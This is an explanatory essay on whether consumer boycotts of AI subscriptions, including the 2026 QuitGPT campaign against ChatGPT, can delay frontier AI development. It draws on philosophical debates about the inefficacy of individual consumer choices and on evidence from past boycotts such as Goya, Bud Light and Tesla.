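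Many companies that make open models are trying to catch up with the frontier labs or overtake them. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, reported that the most popular ones come from large organisations, mostly in the United States and China. Even OpenAI released an open-weight model in 2025. Downloads and OpenRouter's public rankings show which models people are using, and a company could use its model's popularity to attract investors or business customers. A person who switches to Moonshot's newest model withholds money from OpenAI but still adds to the demand for a new and very capable model.

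Investors seem to care more about the use of closed models than open ones. Borri and colleagues measured how closely companies' share prices moved with growth in AI use, then compared the later returns of the most and least exposed companies. The most exposed companies returned 0.52 percentage points a week more than the least exposed when the measure was closed-model use, and 0.23 points more when it was open-weight use. The result covers the whole stock market during a boom and does not show how investors would treat a particular lab. Still, it fits the idea that a token from an open model is a weaker signal of demand than one from a closed model.

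Stronger open models could either increase or reduce frontier labs' investment in new models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses an economic model in which a stronger rival reduces the extra profit a lab earns by improving its own model, as long as prices stay the same and the lab's model has less than 68 per cent of the market. No AI model in the paper's data had more than 47 per cent. On this reasoning, good open models reduce the incentive to invest at the frontier.

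In the same economic model, however, closed labs would keep losing customers to improving open models even if every closed lab stopped developing new models. A thriving open sector would therefore make it harder for them to keep to the agreed pause that PauseAI supporters want. How much one user adds to either effect is unknown, but a boycotter who wants a pause has good reason to avoid the newest open models too.

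The safest choice is an open model that its maker has already replaced with a newer one, run on a computer the user already owns. After the download, the maker receives no money or conversations from the user and can't count any further use. The model won't improve, but it is good enough for many everyday tasks.

Renting an open model lets users choose who gets their money. One effective altruist suggested that an AI safety organisation could host a model such as Qwen or Llama and charge the $15 to $25 a month that people might otherwise pay an AI company. At $0.40 per million tokens, a customer who used 10 million would cost about $4 to serve, leaving $11 to $21 for staff, other costs and safety research. The proposer worried that running a business might corrupt the organisation, and thought probably only a few people would care where their subscription money went.

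## Can one person's refusal make a difference?

If 43 million permanent cancellations would delay the next models by a month, each would delay them by about 0.06 seconds on average. But one person's actual effect may be very different from the average. Philosophers have debated this problem for decades, mostly using the example of buying supermarket chicken, and much of what they say also applies to AI.

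### The inefficacy objection

The inefficacy objection is the claim that one consumer's choice makes no difference to what companies produce. The version in Budolfson (2018), *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, is hard to dismiss because it grants the vegetarian that factory farming causes enormous suffering, that the pleasure of eating chicken is trivial beside it, and that the suffering would end if everyone stopped buying chicken. Budolfson denies only that one shopper can expect to reduce it. A shop, a wholesaler and a processor stand between the shopper and the farm, so a single purchase is unlikely to affect how much the farm produces. Since the shopper does enjoy the meal, people who judge acts by their consequences should, on this argument, conclude that buying the chicken is fine, even though they think it terrible that everyone does.

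Bowman (2026), who runs a university lab, thinks the AI industry does a lot of harm. But he argues in *Against Vibes Part 2* that subscribers don't support it, since investors and lenders pay for nearly everything. He thinks the industry would be just as powerful if the whole world boycotted it.

That claim was doubtful when Bowman wrote it in March 2026, and it looks weaker now because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue covered about 97 per cent of its operating expenses. Bowman also added a note accepting that usage figures may encourage investment, which he found "a pretty compelling argument". The claim about a single subscriber is much harder to refute.

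### Small chances of large effects

The usual reply is that a small chance of a large effect can be worth as much as a certain small effect. Suppose a producer changes its output only in blocks of 1,000 units. Of every 1,000 people who stop buying, 999 change nothing and one causes the producer to make 1,000 fewer units. Nobody knows who that one will be, so each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing 1,000 units. Each person's expected effect is 1/1,000 × 1,000, or one unit, the same as if the producer made one fewer unit for each person who stopped buying.

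Peter Singer made this argument about vegetarians in 1980, in a passage that Budolfson quotes. He wrote that, for a utilitarian, a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens is as good as saving ten for certain. Alastair Norcross used similar numbers in 2004. If the industry notices only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and each of them used to eat 25 chickens a year, then one more vegetarian has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds.

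Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. A light on the counter turns yellow when the next sale will trigger a new order, condemning 25 more chickens. Any other sale condemns none. Real counters have no light, so each customer faces a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order. More generally, if n purchases together do harm B and give enjoyment g, the expected value of each is (g − B)/n, which is negative whenever the purchases together do more harm than good.

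### Buffers

Budolfson replies that the chance of triggering a change can be far below 1/n. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next, so a customer has some chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts. But sales have stayed well below 18,000 for years, so that chance is far below 1 in 5,000, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Budolfson thinks meat is similar. Every stage of the supply chain has some slack, such as meat that passes its date and goes into dog food, and this slack absorbs small changes in sales.

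Barrett and Raskoff (2023), in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, give a numerical example of a similar case. A shop orders 10,000 chickens a month and will cut its order to 9,500 only if it sells fewer than 9,500. It sells between 9,600 and 9,900 unless something unusual happens, which has a 1 per cent chance. One customer has a 1 in 500 chance of changing the order in that unusual case and no chance otherwise, so the overall chance is 1 in 50,000. Not buying a chicken therefore reduces the expected order by 500/50,000, or a hundredth of a chicken.

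McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, reply that shoppers don't know any of this about their own shop. A customer can't tell from waste in the system how close the next purchase is to a threshold, and a shop that is throwing a lot away may be about to cut its order. Profit margins in farming and food retail are thin, so firms keep slack as small as they can. Most farmers carry on when the price falls a little, but some are always close to quitting, and a small drop in demand can put them out of business. McMullen and Halteman estimate that the smallest adjustment a chicken distributor can make is to delay one farm's delivery by a day. An average farm raises 329,000 birds a year, or about 900 a day, so each purchase has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds.

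They also point out that a purchase can matter even if it triggers nothing at the time, because a chicken left on the shelf is still there when the shop next decides what to order. Votes don't carry over to the next election in this way.

Barrett and Raskoff are not persuaded that the argument holds just because shoppers don't know whether their purchase will change a shop's order. A shop bases its order on a sales forecast, so the sales figure that would lead it to change the order is usually some distance from the likely one. Shoppers can work that out without knowing either figure. Barrett and Raskoff therefore think it overconfident to insist that a typical shopper's expected effect is large enough to create a duty to go vegan.

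The best reply I know of in this literature is *Counting Your Chickens* (2022), in which Isaacs, Lerner and Russell concede that the 1/n rule can fail. They start instead from an economic estimate that buying a million more chickens leads farms to raise about 760,000 more, so their argument does not depend on what happens in any one shop.

Nobody can predict to within a few million how many chickens Americans will buy this year. Large buffers may mean that some purchases have no effect on production and others have a large one, but a shopper can't tell which kind a given purchase is, so its expected effect is close to the average. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that if the uncertainty follows a bell curve around 9.6 billion birds with a standard deviation of 10 million, buying one chicken increases the expected number that farms raise by at least 0.68. They also answer the objection that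 the signal fades along the supply chain. If each link lost nine in ten signals, a million purchases would lose the same share of their effect as one purchase, yet production clearly responds to millions of purchases.

### Which picture fits an AI lab?

Most subscribers pay the lab directly or through an app store, so there is no wholesaler whose orders might stay the same after a cancellation. A cancelled $20 plan lowers the lab's revenue by $20 a month. If even small drops in revenue reduced spending on new models, no minimum number of cancellations would be needed, and each one would be certain to delay development slightly.

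In practice labs commit to data centres in very large amounts. Suppose a lab expects revenue of $60 billion next year and will drop a $5 billion data-centre order if revenue falls below a certain line. One $240 subscription decides the matter only if revenue would otherwise land within $240 of that line. The chance of this depends on how far away the line is and how uncertain the forecast is. With a bell curve around $60 billion, it works out as follows:

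| Standard deviation of the forecast | Lab drops the order below | Chance that one subscription decides | Expected cut in building |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 billion | 1 in 170 million | $29 |
| $10 billion | $30 billion | 1 in 9.4 billion | 53 cents |
| $2 billion | $50 billion | 1 in 5.6 trillion | 0.1 cents |

The bottom row is Richard's T-shirt business, which has steady sales far from the threshold. Frontier labs look more like the top row. In late 2026, OpenAI had to plan around sales a fifth below expectations, which no chicken seller has to do. A lab also makes more than one decision that could depend on revenue. If every $5 billion step in revenue determined whether a lab did another $5 billion of building, the expected cuts from one cancellation would add up to about $240, the full price of the subscription.

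Funding rounds work similarly. At OpenAI's late-2026 valuation of about 25 times revenue, a $240 subscription supports $6,000 of valuation. Investors negotiating a valuation of more than a trillion dollars will not adjust it by $6,000. If they round it to a multiple of $10 billion, one subscription has about a 1 in 1.7 million chance of moving it by $10 billion, so its average effect is still $6,000.

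A lab's main buffer is its cash, and OpenAI had $130 billion of it. Richard burns his unsold shirts at the end of the month, so the next month starts as though nobody had stayed away. But a lab that loses $240 and builds its data centre anyway starts the following year with $240 less cash. Because cash doesn't spoil, McMullen and Halteman's point about the unsold chicken applies more strongly to money, and a large reserve mostly postpones the effect.

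If a lab could always replace lost revenue by selling a few more shares, as the dilution objection holds, cancelling would achieve nothing whether one person did it or a million. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, argues that with buffers in general, the best reasons for one person not to bother tend to be equally good reasons for the group not to bother.

The main doubt about an AI boycott is therefore whether a large one would slow the labs. Economists have measured how chicken production responds to demand, but nobody has done the same for frontier AI development. Someone who believes that 43 million people could cause a month's delay should also believe that each of them contributes roughly a 43-millionth of it in expectation. Leakage and switching to rivals reduce both the total delay and each person's expected contribution.

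### What is six-hundredths of a second worth?

A delay that short seems too small for anyone to care about. Kagan discusses a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current by too little for the victim to feel. He thinks such cases are harder than the butcher's case, because if no single switch changes how the victim feels, there may be no chance that any one switch matters.

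A delay to AI is closer to the butcher's case. Delaying a model by a fraction of a second helps only if it allows a law or a safety technique to be in place before the model arrives, and the chance that any given fraction of a second makes that difference is very small.

Suppose a month's delay would lower the chance of AI killing everyone by 1 in 100,000. One person's share of that reduction would be about 1 in 4.3 trillion. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to a 1 in 540 chance of saving one life, which many people would think worth giving up a subscription for. If the month lowered the risk by only 1 in a billion, the equivalent would be 1 in 5.4 million. These inputs are invented, and some people think a delay caused by a boycott would raise the risk. But the fact that one person's effect is small does not by itself show that it is negligible.

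Some philosophers distrust this use of expected value. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that Julia Nefsky, in a survey in *Philosophy Compass*, was sceptical that expected value solves the problem when either the chance of making a difference or the difference itself is tiny. Both are tiny when one person cancels a subscription.

### The killer's restaurant

Some people would refuse to use chatbots even if they were sure it changed nothing. In an online discussion among people worried about AI, one participant accepted that their chatbot use made almost no difference but still felt disdain for chatbots. They compared using one to eating at the best restaurant in town when it is run by a man who killed your family and got away with it. Eating there would do no further harm, but most people would never consider it.

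Another participant thought using chatbots was an easy decision because they made this person several per cent more productive, over a billion people were using them, and a boycott was nowhere near the best or most feasible way to help the world. This person also rejected the restaurant analogy, because OpenAI had developed ChatGPT recklessly rather than maliciously, and some open models didn't even involve greed. The first participant answered that people would avoid the restaurant even if its owner had killed through recklessness.

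That answer seems right, but a bigger difference is that the restaurant owner has already killed, whereas the disaster these people fear from AI has not happened and may never happen. The diner is refusing to be on friendly terms with someone who did a known wrong, while someone who refuses to subscribe to an AI model is reacting to a risk that reasonable people judge very differently. But a subscription helps pay for the work the refuser fears, and the restaurant's takings don't pay for more killing. A closer comparison would be a restaurant whose owner spends the profits on storing explosives under the town, because part of the reason to stay away would be where the money goes.

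### Complicity

A person is complicit in a wrong by taking part in it, supporting it or profiting from it, even if it would have happened anyway. McMullen and Halteman describe two versions of this idea from the debate about meat. Elizabeth Harman considers whether a consumer is a joint cause of the harm even though one purchase is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Adrienne Martin argues that meat buyers belong to a group whose function is to signal demand, and that they share responsibility for what it does. Martin's version applies well to AI because labs show investors how many subscribers they have.

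Budolfson objects that inefficacy undermines complicity too, because a buyer whose purchase never affects a farm's revenue hasn't supported the farm. This is a serious objection to the complicity argument against buying chicken, but less serious for AI subscriptions, because a subscriber's $20 reaches the lab whether or not it changes any model. The exceptions are heavy users on flat-rate plans and free users, who may cost a lab more than they bring in. Bowman uses some paid models free through his university job and regards the cost to the industry as a small bonus.

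The complicity argument can also count too many purchases as support. Ted Warfield, another philosopher in the meat debate, notes that paying a phone bill supports factory farms, because phone company workers buy chicken. Buying groceries can likewise help pay for someone else's ChatGPT subscription. McMullen and Halteman reply that the amounts are very different. They estimate that $100 spent on a phone bill leads to about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs. A sensible version of the complicity argument can therefore condemn paying for a subscription without condemning buying groceries.

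*Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (de Fine Licht, 2025) raises an objection that is harder to set aside. It concerns universities that ban generative AI because of its energy use and the treatment of its workers. Universities also buy computers, whose materials come from mines that pollute and exploit people. If taking part in harm were enough to require a ban, universities would have to give up computers too. The objection applies directly to people who boycott AI over jobs or electricity. Those who fear catastrophe can answer that laptops don't threaten to kill everyone, but then their argument depends heavily on the size of the risk.

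### Integrity

Integrity here means living by one's own convictions. Someone else in the chatbot discussion had given up ChatGPT and compared the decision to veganism, because it was becoming a moral choice about how to live. They meant to keep to it without being militant or thinking less of friends who used the product. They found it absurd to justify using ChatGPT by its productivity when the long-term result might be disaster. Bowman argues that paying does no direct harm, but he also largely refuses to pay because he thinks it is important to draw a line. He has spent only $10, on experiments.

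However, integrity supports acting on whatever a person already believes. The participant who thought a boycott was a poor use of effort would show just as much integrity by subscribing and using the extra productivity for something better. Integrity also gives other people no reason to join the boycott.

That may be acceptable if abstaining is admirable but not required. In *The Inefficacy Objection and New Ethical Veganism*, Schwarz (2025) argues that being vegan is morally good but not necessarily a duty. It could be a virtue, for example, or something beyond what morality demands. The person who gave up ChatGPT without blaming anyone else seems to hold roughly this view.

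### Doing one's part

Barrett and Raskoff think complicity misses the point, because the reason to be vegan should have something to do with reducing animal suffering. They argue that vegans as a group do reduce it, whether or not any one of them makes a difference. On their view, people who eat meat while others do this work are free riding, like someone who enjoys a clean shared kitchen but never washes up. They think this is wrong even for people who don't care about animals.

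This argument applies only if a group is already making a difference, and AI abstainers hardly are. Even ten million people giving up all frontier labs' products would delay OpenAI and Anthropic by only about a week, so there is almost no delay for others to free ride on. The reason to join would get stronger as a boycott grew, but until one is large enough to matter, a person who wants to do their part might do better to help organise one. De Fine Licht thinks universities that acted together could put real pressure on AI companies, which want them as customers and as a source of staff.

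The case for joining a boycott also depends on what else a person could be doing. Kagan describes five people who together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each takes credit for five lives, the fifth seems justified in joining the others instead of saving someone else who will otherwise die, which is plainly wrong. Someone who spends their evenings campaigning for AI regulation is already working toward the same goal, so it would be odd to call them a free rider for drafting their letters with ChatGPT.

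### What if everyone did that?

People often object to a selfish act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Kagan discusses two theories that build on this question. One forbids any act that would have bad results if everyone did it. The other, rule consequentialism, requires people to follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Under either theory, a purchase can be wrong even if it does no harm by itself.

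If every consumer left OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies would lose about a third of their revenue. As a rough estimate, on the same assumptions as the 43 million figure, that would delay them by a little over four months. The delay would be much longer if businesses left too. Someone who thinks such a delay would be good could want everyone to follow a rule against paying these companies.

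Kagan objects that both theories give up the idea that an act is right or wrong because of its own consequences. A rule that would work if everyone followed it may achieve very little when hardly anyone does, and most people still pay for or use chatbots.

The answer also depends on how one words the rule. "Pay only if you also campaign for regulation" might have better results than "never pay a frontier lab" if everyone followed it, since people would keep the tools and governments would face a billion campaigners. De Fine Licht similarly suggests that universities could adopt the rule of using AI while pressing companies to treat workers better and use less energy. Someone who fears that regulation will come too late would choose the stricter rule, but would do so because of its expected effects.

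## What have consumer boycotts achieved, including the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT?

Boycotts that make the national news in the United States win some concession about a quarter of the time, mostly without much effect on sales. A few companies have lost a large share of their customers for months or years because of a boycott. QuitGPT, the 2026 campaign against ChatGPT, set off a sharp one-day rise in uninstalls and probably contributed to a change in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. But ChatGPT had about twice as many paying users in December as when the campaign began, and there is no evidence that the campaign delayed a model.

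### How often do companies give way?

In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, the sociologist Brayden King (2011) used five national newspapers to find 133 boycotts of companies listed on US stock markets between 1990 and 2005. Some had several targets, making 189 targets in all. King cites estimates, one of them his own, that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In a later sample of 210 boycotts, about 22 per cent ended with the company giving way, according to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of the business school where King works.

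These rates probably overstate how often boycotts succeed, because King counted only those that a national newspaper had covered. The concessions could also be small. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement he considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would spend 35 per cent more with minority-owned businesses. A frontier lab that stopped building stronger models would be giving up much more than an advertisement, so the one-in-four rate is a poor guide to whether a lab would agree to stop.

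Companies seem to give in to boycotts mainly because of bad publicity. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King said in Northwestern IPR's 2017 interview *Do Boycotts Work?*. People who denounce a company often keep buying from it out of habit, and others were never its customers, like the animal rights activists who boycott KFC. King found that media attention predicted success better than the number of people who signed a petition or stopped buying. His 2008 paper, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, reports that media attention had a stronger effect on companies whose reputations had recently fallen.

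In the 2011 paper, King compared each target's share price over two days with what its usual relationship to the market would predict, and found an average fall of 0.46 per cent when a boycott began. Most boycotts then received little coverage, with the average target appearing in only 0.59 further articles over the next six months. When coverage continued, each earlier article added about 0.63 percentage points to the fall that followed a new one.

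Highly admired companies' share prices fell little at first, but newspapers then gave boycotts against them 4.4 times as much further coverage as boycotts against companies outside *Fortune* magazine's ranking. Celebrity support and public demonstrations also brought more coverage, though neither clearly affected share prices at first.

### Goya, Bud Light and Tesla

Researchers have measured sales for a few boycotts, and the results vary enormously.

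In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, which sells Latin American food, praised President Trump at the White House. Many Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters replied with a "buycott", urging people to buy Goya. Sales rose by 22 per cent over the next two weeks, and by 56 per cent in heavily Republican counties, according to a study of 33,486 households that bought Goya products, described in Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023). Latino customers did not buy less. INFORMS's *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?* reports a slight, temporary dip in heavily Democratic counties. After three weeks the researchers could no longer detect a rise in sales.

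Goya's chief executive said "Hell no" when asked if he would apologise, according to Legal Insurrection's *Democrat-Driven Anti-Trump Boycott of Goya Foods Actually Helped Sales*. He had little reason to, since the controversy had brought in customers. Only 7 per cent of American households bought Goya regularly, so far more people could start buying it in support than could stop.

The same researchers found that Spotify kept gaining subscribers despite a boycott. Spotify is a closer comparison with ChatGPT because it also sells monthly subscriptions. Jura Liaukonyte, one of the researchers, said in MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) that the boycotts they had studied peaked and died out within two or three weeks.

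Bud Light was an exception. In April 2023 the beer brand worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, on a social media promotion, and prominent conservatives called for a boycott. Purchase records from 150,000 households show sales about 28 per cent below earlier years over the next three months. Sales were 32 per cent below earlier years in the last quarter of 2023.

Part of the reason was that other light beers taste much the same, so boycotters gave up little. Shops and bars then gave Bud Light less space, which made it harder to find for people who weren't boycotting it. As a result, sales kept falling in Democratic counties, where fewer people had joined the boycott. The company put the managers responsible for the promotion on leave, but this kept the story in the news and did not win the customers back.

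The trade site Everything-PR estimates that Bud Light will sell 12.7 million barrels in 2026, compared with 28.3 million in 2019. It warns that the two figures come from different measures, and the brand had been shrinking since 2008, so the boycott explains only part of the decline. Bud Light's owner has done better than the brand. The same company owns Michelob Ultra and Busch Light, which gained more market share in 2026 than any other beers, so anyone who switched to either of them is still buying from the brewer they meant to punish.

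Tesla probably lost more sales than either. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022, then campaigned for Trump and led his effort to shrink the federal government. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compared registrations in counties with more and fewer Democratic voters. Tesla sales had been growing fastest in the most Democratic counties, but this reversed after October 2022. The paper estimates that, if not for Musk's politics, Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more cars in the US between then and April 2025, in addition to the roughly 1.5 million it did sell.

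Industry analysts told Axios they doubted that the effect was so large (*Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds*, 2025). One of the study's two main estimates assumes that, without Musk's politics, Democrats and Republicans would have changed their minds about Teslas and rival electric cars in the same way. The economists checked this for the years before 2022, but nobody can check it for the years after. The other estimate relies on different assumptions and is similar.

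Nearly every buyer Tesla lost in the backlash bought another company's electric or hybrid car. Rivals sold 17 to 22 per cent more of these cars than they otherwise would have, so the backlash hardly hurt the electric car industry as a whole, even though it hurt Tesla a great deal.

Some of those customers have come back, or new ones have replaced them. Tesla delivered 480,126 cars worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, 25 per cent more than a year earlier, as Europeans who had been furious with Musk began buying again (ABC News, *Tesla sales rose last quarter*, 2026). By October the company was on course to end two years of falling sales (Rooprai and Sriram, *Tesla's car business back on growth path*, 2026). In the United States, its share of electric car sales rose from a record low of 41 per cent in 2025 to 52 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, but it sold 16 per cent fewer cars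 there than a year before because the electric car market had shrunk by 30 per cent (Otts, *Tesla Is Reclaiming the U.S. EV Market as Legacy Automakers Retreat*, 2026).

Whether Tesla changed is harder to judge. In early 2025, investors pleaded with Musk to give the company more attention (Fortune, 2025). He left his government post that May, but his temporary appointment was about to reach its legal limit anyway. As car sales fell, he encouraged investors to think about robots and self-driving taxis instead. They seem to have been persuaded, since in October 2026 they valued Tesla at about $1.4 trillion, mostly for products it had hardly begun to sell.

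Tesla suffered one of the largest consumer backlashes on record, and its chief executive responded by committing the company more heavily to AI. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping to slow AI. Much of the frontier labs' valuation also depends on future products, so they could respond to weak sales by promising a more powerful model.

Customers can replace ChatGPT easily, as they could Bud Light. But people drink beer in front of their friends, and drinkers who described themselves as social were more likely to give up Bud Light than those who mostly drank in private. People mostly use chatbots alone. Stores can also take shelf space away from a beer that stops selling, whereas an app that loses users may drop down the app store's rankings but can still be found with a search.

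### How QuitGPT began

QuitGPT started before the Pentagon deal that made it famous. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes a loose coalition of activists that formed after public records revealed a political donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman had given $25 million to MAGA Inc, a fundraising group that supports Trump, and was its largest donor of 2025. According to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), he gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. The activists also objected to government contracts, particularly to a ChatGPT-powered screening tool used by the immigration agency ICE.

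The campaign quickly found famous supporters. The actor Mark Ruffalo posted about it on Instagram, and fnnews (2026) reported that the post had more than 40 million views by 19 February. Scott Galloway, a business professor known for criticising technology companies, also backed the campaign.

Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, made the most developed case for the ChatGPT boycott. He compared it to the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, which targeted one company in one city and helped to end segregation on buses. He argued that a boycott of ChatGPT could also work because OpenAI was fragile. Its market share had fallen from 69 to 45 per cent in a year, it spent three dollars for every dollar it earned, and it was on track to lose $14 billion in 2026. Investors were also watching its subscriber numbers closely. He added that users could leave in ten seconds and that the alternatives were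 at least as good.

The market share figures match estimates by the research firm Apptopia, but they cover only mobile use in the United States. They also compare January 2025 with January 2026, so the decline was well under way before most people had heard of QuitGPT. ChatGPT may still have gained users as its share fell, because the market was growing fast.

The financial figures are inconsistent. If OpenAI spent $3 for every $1 it earned, a loss of $14 billion would mean revenue of only $7 billion, but its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in late 2025. QuitGPT went further on its website, saying that OpenAI was losing three times as much as it earned and telling supporters, "We can push OpenAI over the edge." OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about as large as the loss Bregman expected for the whole year, but investors kept covering its losses.

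Bregman's claim that it was easy to leave was better supported. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) judged that switching to Claude or Gemini no longer meant giving up capability. But easy switching also makes it easy to return.

The comparison with Montgomery is weaker. Most of that city's bus passengers were Black, so the boycotters could withhold most of the bus company's fares. They walked or shared cars for more than a year, and the buses desegregated only after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against the city. QuitGPT could not withhold a comparable share of OpenAI's revenue, and it had no court case that could force the company to change.

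Even so, King's findings suggest that the activists chose a good target. OpenAI was large and famous, it was losing ground to rivals, and a celebrity had joined the campaign. Such companies tend to attract coverage and are more likely to make concessions. One effective altruist whom Bregman nearly convinced asked whether even a 5 per cent chance of harming or reforming OpenAI would justify funding the campaign. That seems a reasonable question, provided the donor cares about the possible reform.

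### The Pentagon deal

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. By February 2026 the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he could not agree "in good conscience" (Farrant, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). Talks broke down on 27 February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to put models on the Pentagon's classified network.

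To many users, OpenAI appeared to have taken the work that Anthropic had refused on principle, but accounts of the terms conflicted. QuitGPT said that OpenAI had agreed to "any lawful purpose", including killer robots and mass surveillance, whereas Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that the Pentagon had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed to "technical safeguards" in the contract, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported widespread scepticism. On 3 March protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

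### What the app figures show

The most widely quoted number from that weekend comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported its estimate that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before.

A rise of 295 per cent means that nearly four times as many people removed the app on Saturday as on Friday, but we can't tell from the percentage alone how many people that was. Saturday's total would be 39,500 if 10,000 Americans had removed it on Friday, and 197,500 if 50,000 had. Even the larger total is less than a tenth of one per cent of the 250.5 million people a day who were still using ChatGPT on their phones around the world, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash*.

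It was clearly an unusual day. Tech Digest gives a typical day-over-day rate of 9 per cent for the previous month. This is probably the average size of the daily rises and falls, since growth of 9 per cent every day would have multiplied uninstalls thirteenfold in 30 days.

But removing the app doesn't cancel a subscription. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and subscribers keep paying until they cancel. People who delete the app can also reinstall it a few days later or keep using the website.

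Downloads are easier to interpret because Sensor Tower's changes cover several days in a row. ChatGPT's US downloads rose by 14 per cent on the Friday, before the deal became public, then fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and 5 per cent on Sunday. Claude's rose by 37 per cent on Friday and 51 per cent on Saturday. Multiplying the changes together gives each day's level as a percentage of Thursday's:

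| | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | 100 | 114 | 99 | 94 |
| Claude downloads | 100 | 137 | 207 | not given |

ChatGPT had only about 6 per cent fewer new downloads on Sunday than on Thursday. Claude's downloads had doubled in two days, and it overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app chart, leaving ChatGPT second. The clearest effect of the weekend was a buycott for Anthropic, much like the one that helped Goya, except that the boycotters themselves did the buying.

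### How many people quit?

QuitGPT's own totals are much larger, but they can include people who kept paying for ChatGPT. The campaign reported 700,000 participants in February, 1.5 million in the days after the Pentagon deal, and later more than 2.5 million. In February its website defined the total as people who had shared the boycott on social media or joined on the site. Farrant also lists cancelled subscriptions among the actions behind the 1.5 million.

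News coverage often lost this distinction. Tom's Guide's headline had 700,000 users "ditching" ChatGPT, and *AI rivalry has strengthened as software services get hit*, an article from February, called them subscribers. King would expect a gap between the pledges and the cancellations. Consumers have "an empowered voice but weak behavioral will", he said in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*

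According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers at the time of the boycott, or about one paying user in 18. If the same share of QuitGPT's 1.5 million participants were paying, and all of them cancelled, OpenAI lost about 83,000 subscriptions. At $240 a year each, that is roughly $20 million, or 0.1 per cent of its annualised revenue.

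People who boycott ChatGPT are probably more likely than other users to have been paying for it, so the true figure could be higher. At most, 1.5 million cancellations would have cost OpenAI $360 million a year, about 1.8 per cent of its revenue at the time. On the assumptions behind the 43 million estimate, losses in that range would delay OpenAI by eight hours to six days.

### What happened to ChatGPT afterwards

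ChatGPT kept growing:

| | When QuitGPT began | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | about 900 million | about 1.2 billion |
| Paying users | about 50 million | more than 100 million |
| Annualised revenue | more than $20 billion | about $50 billion |

This growth rules out the collapse that QuitGPT hoped for, but not a smaller effect. If the boycott had permanently removed a million subscribers, ChatGPT would have gained 50 million instead of 51 million, and nobody could have told the difference from OpenAI's announcements.

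ChatGPT's market share fell over the same period, but the decline began well before the boycott. Fortune (2026), citing data from the web analytics firm Similarweb, reported that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 5.6 per cent in December 2025 while visits to Gemini's rose by 28.4 per cent. ChatGPT's traffic recovered somewhat in January but stayed below its October peak. By then Gemini had 750 million monthly users, and Google could promote it to everyone who used its search engine or an Android phone. Rival models had also become about as good as OpenAI's for many purposes, which gave people a non-political reason to leave.

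Anthropic's share of paying customers tripled in early 2026, but that too has more than one possible explanation. Some people were leaving OpenAI in protest, but Claude 4.6 or the free publicity from Anthropic's fight with the government may have attracted others. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, more than six months after the weekend of the uninstalls. Business customers' poor opinion of GPT-6.2 is a more obvious explanation for at least part of the stall.

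Gillingham and colleagues' method could help to separate these causes of ChatGPT's lost share. A better Claude or a cheaper Gemini should appeal to people of both parties, whereas a backlash over Trump and ICE should be strongest in Democratic areas. If ChatGPT subscriptions did worse there than elsewhere after February 2026, the difference would be a fair estimate of the boycott's effect.

### Did the boycott change OpenAI's contract?

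OpenAI amended the Pentagon deal within days of announcing it, adding wording against the deliberate use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted the company had rushed the original announcement.

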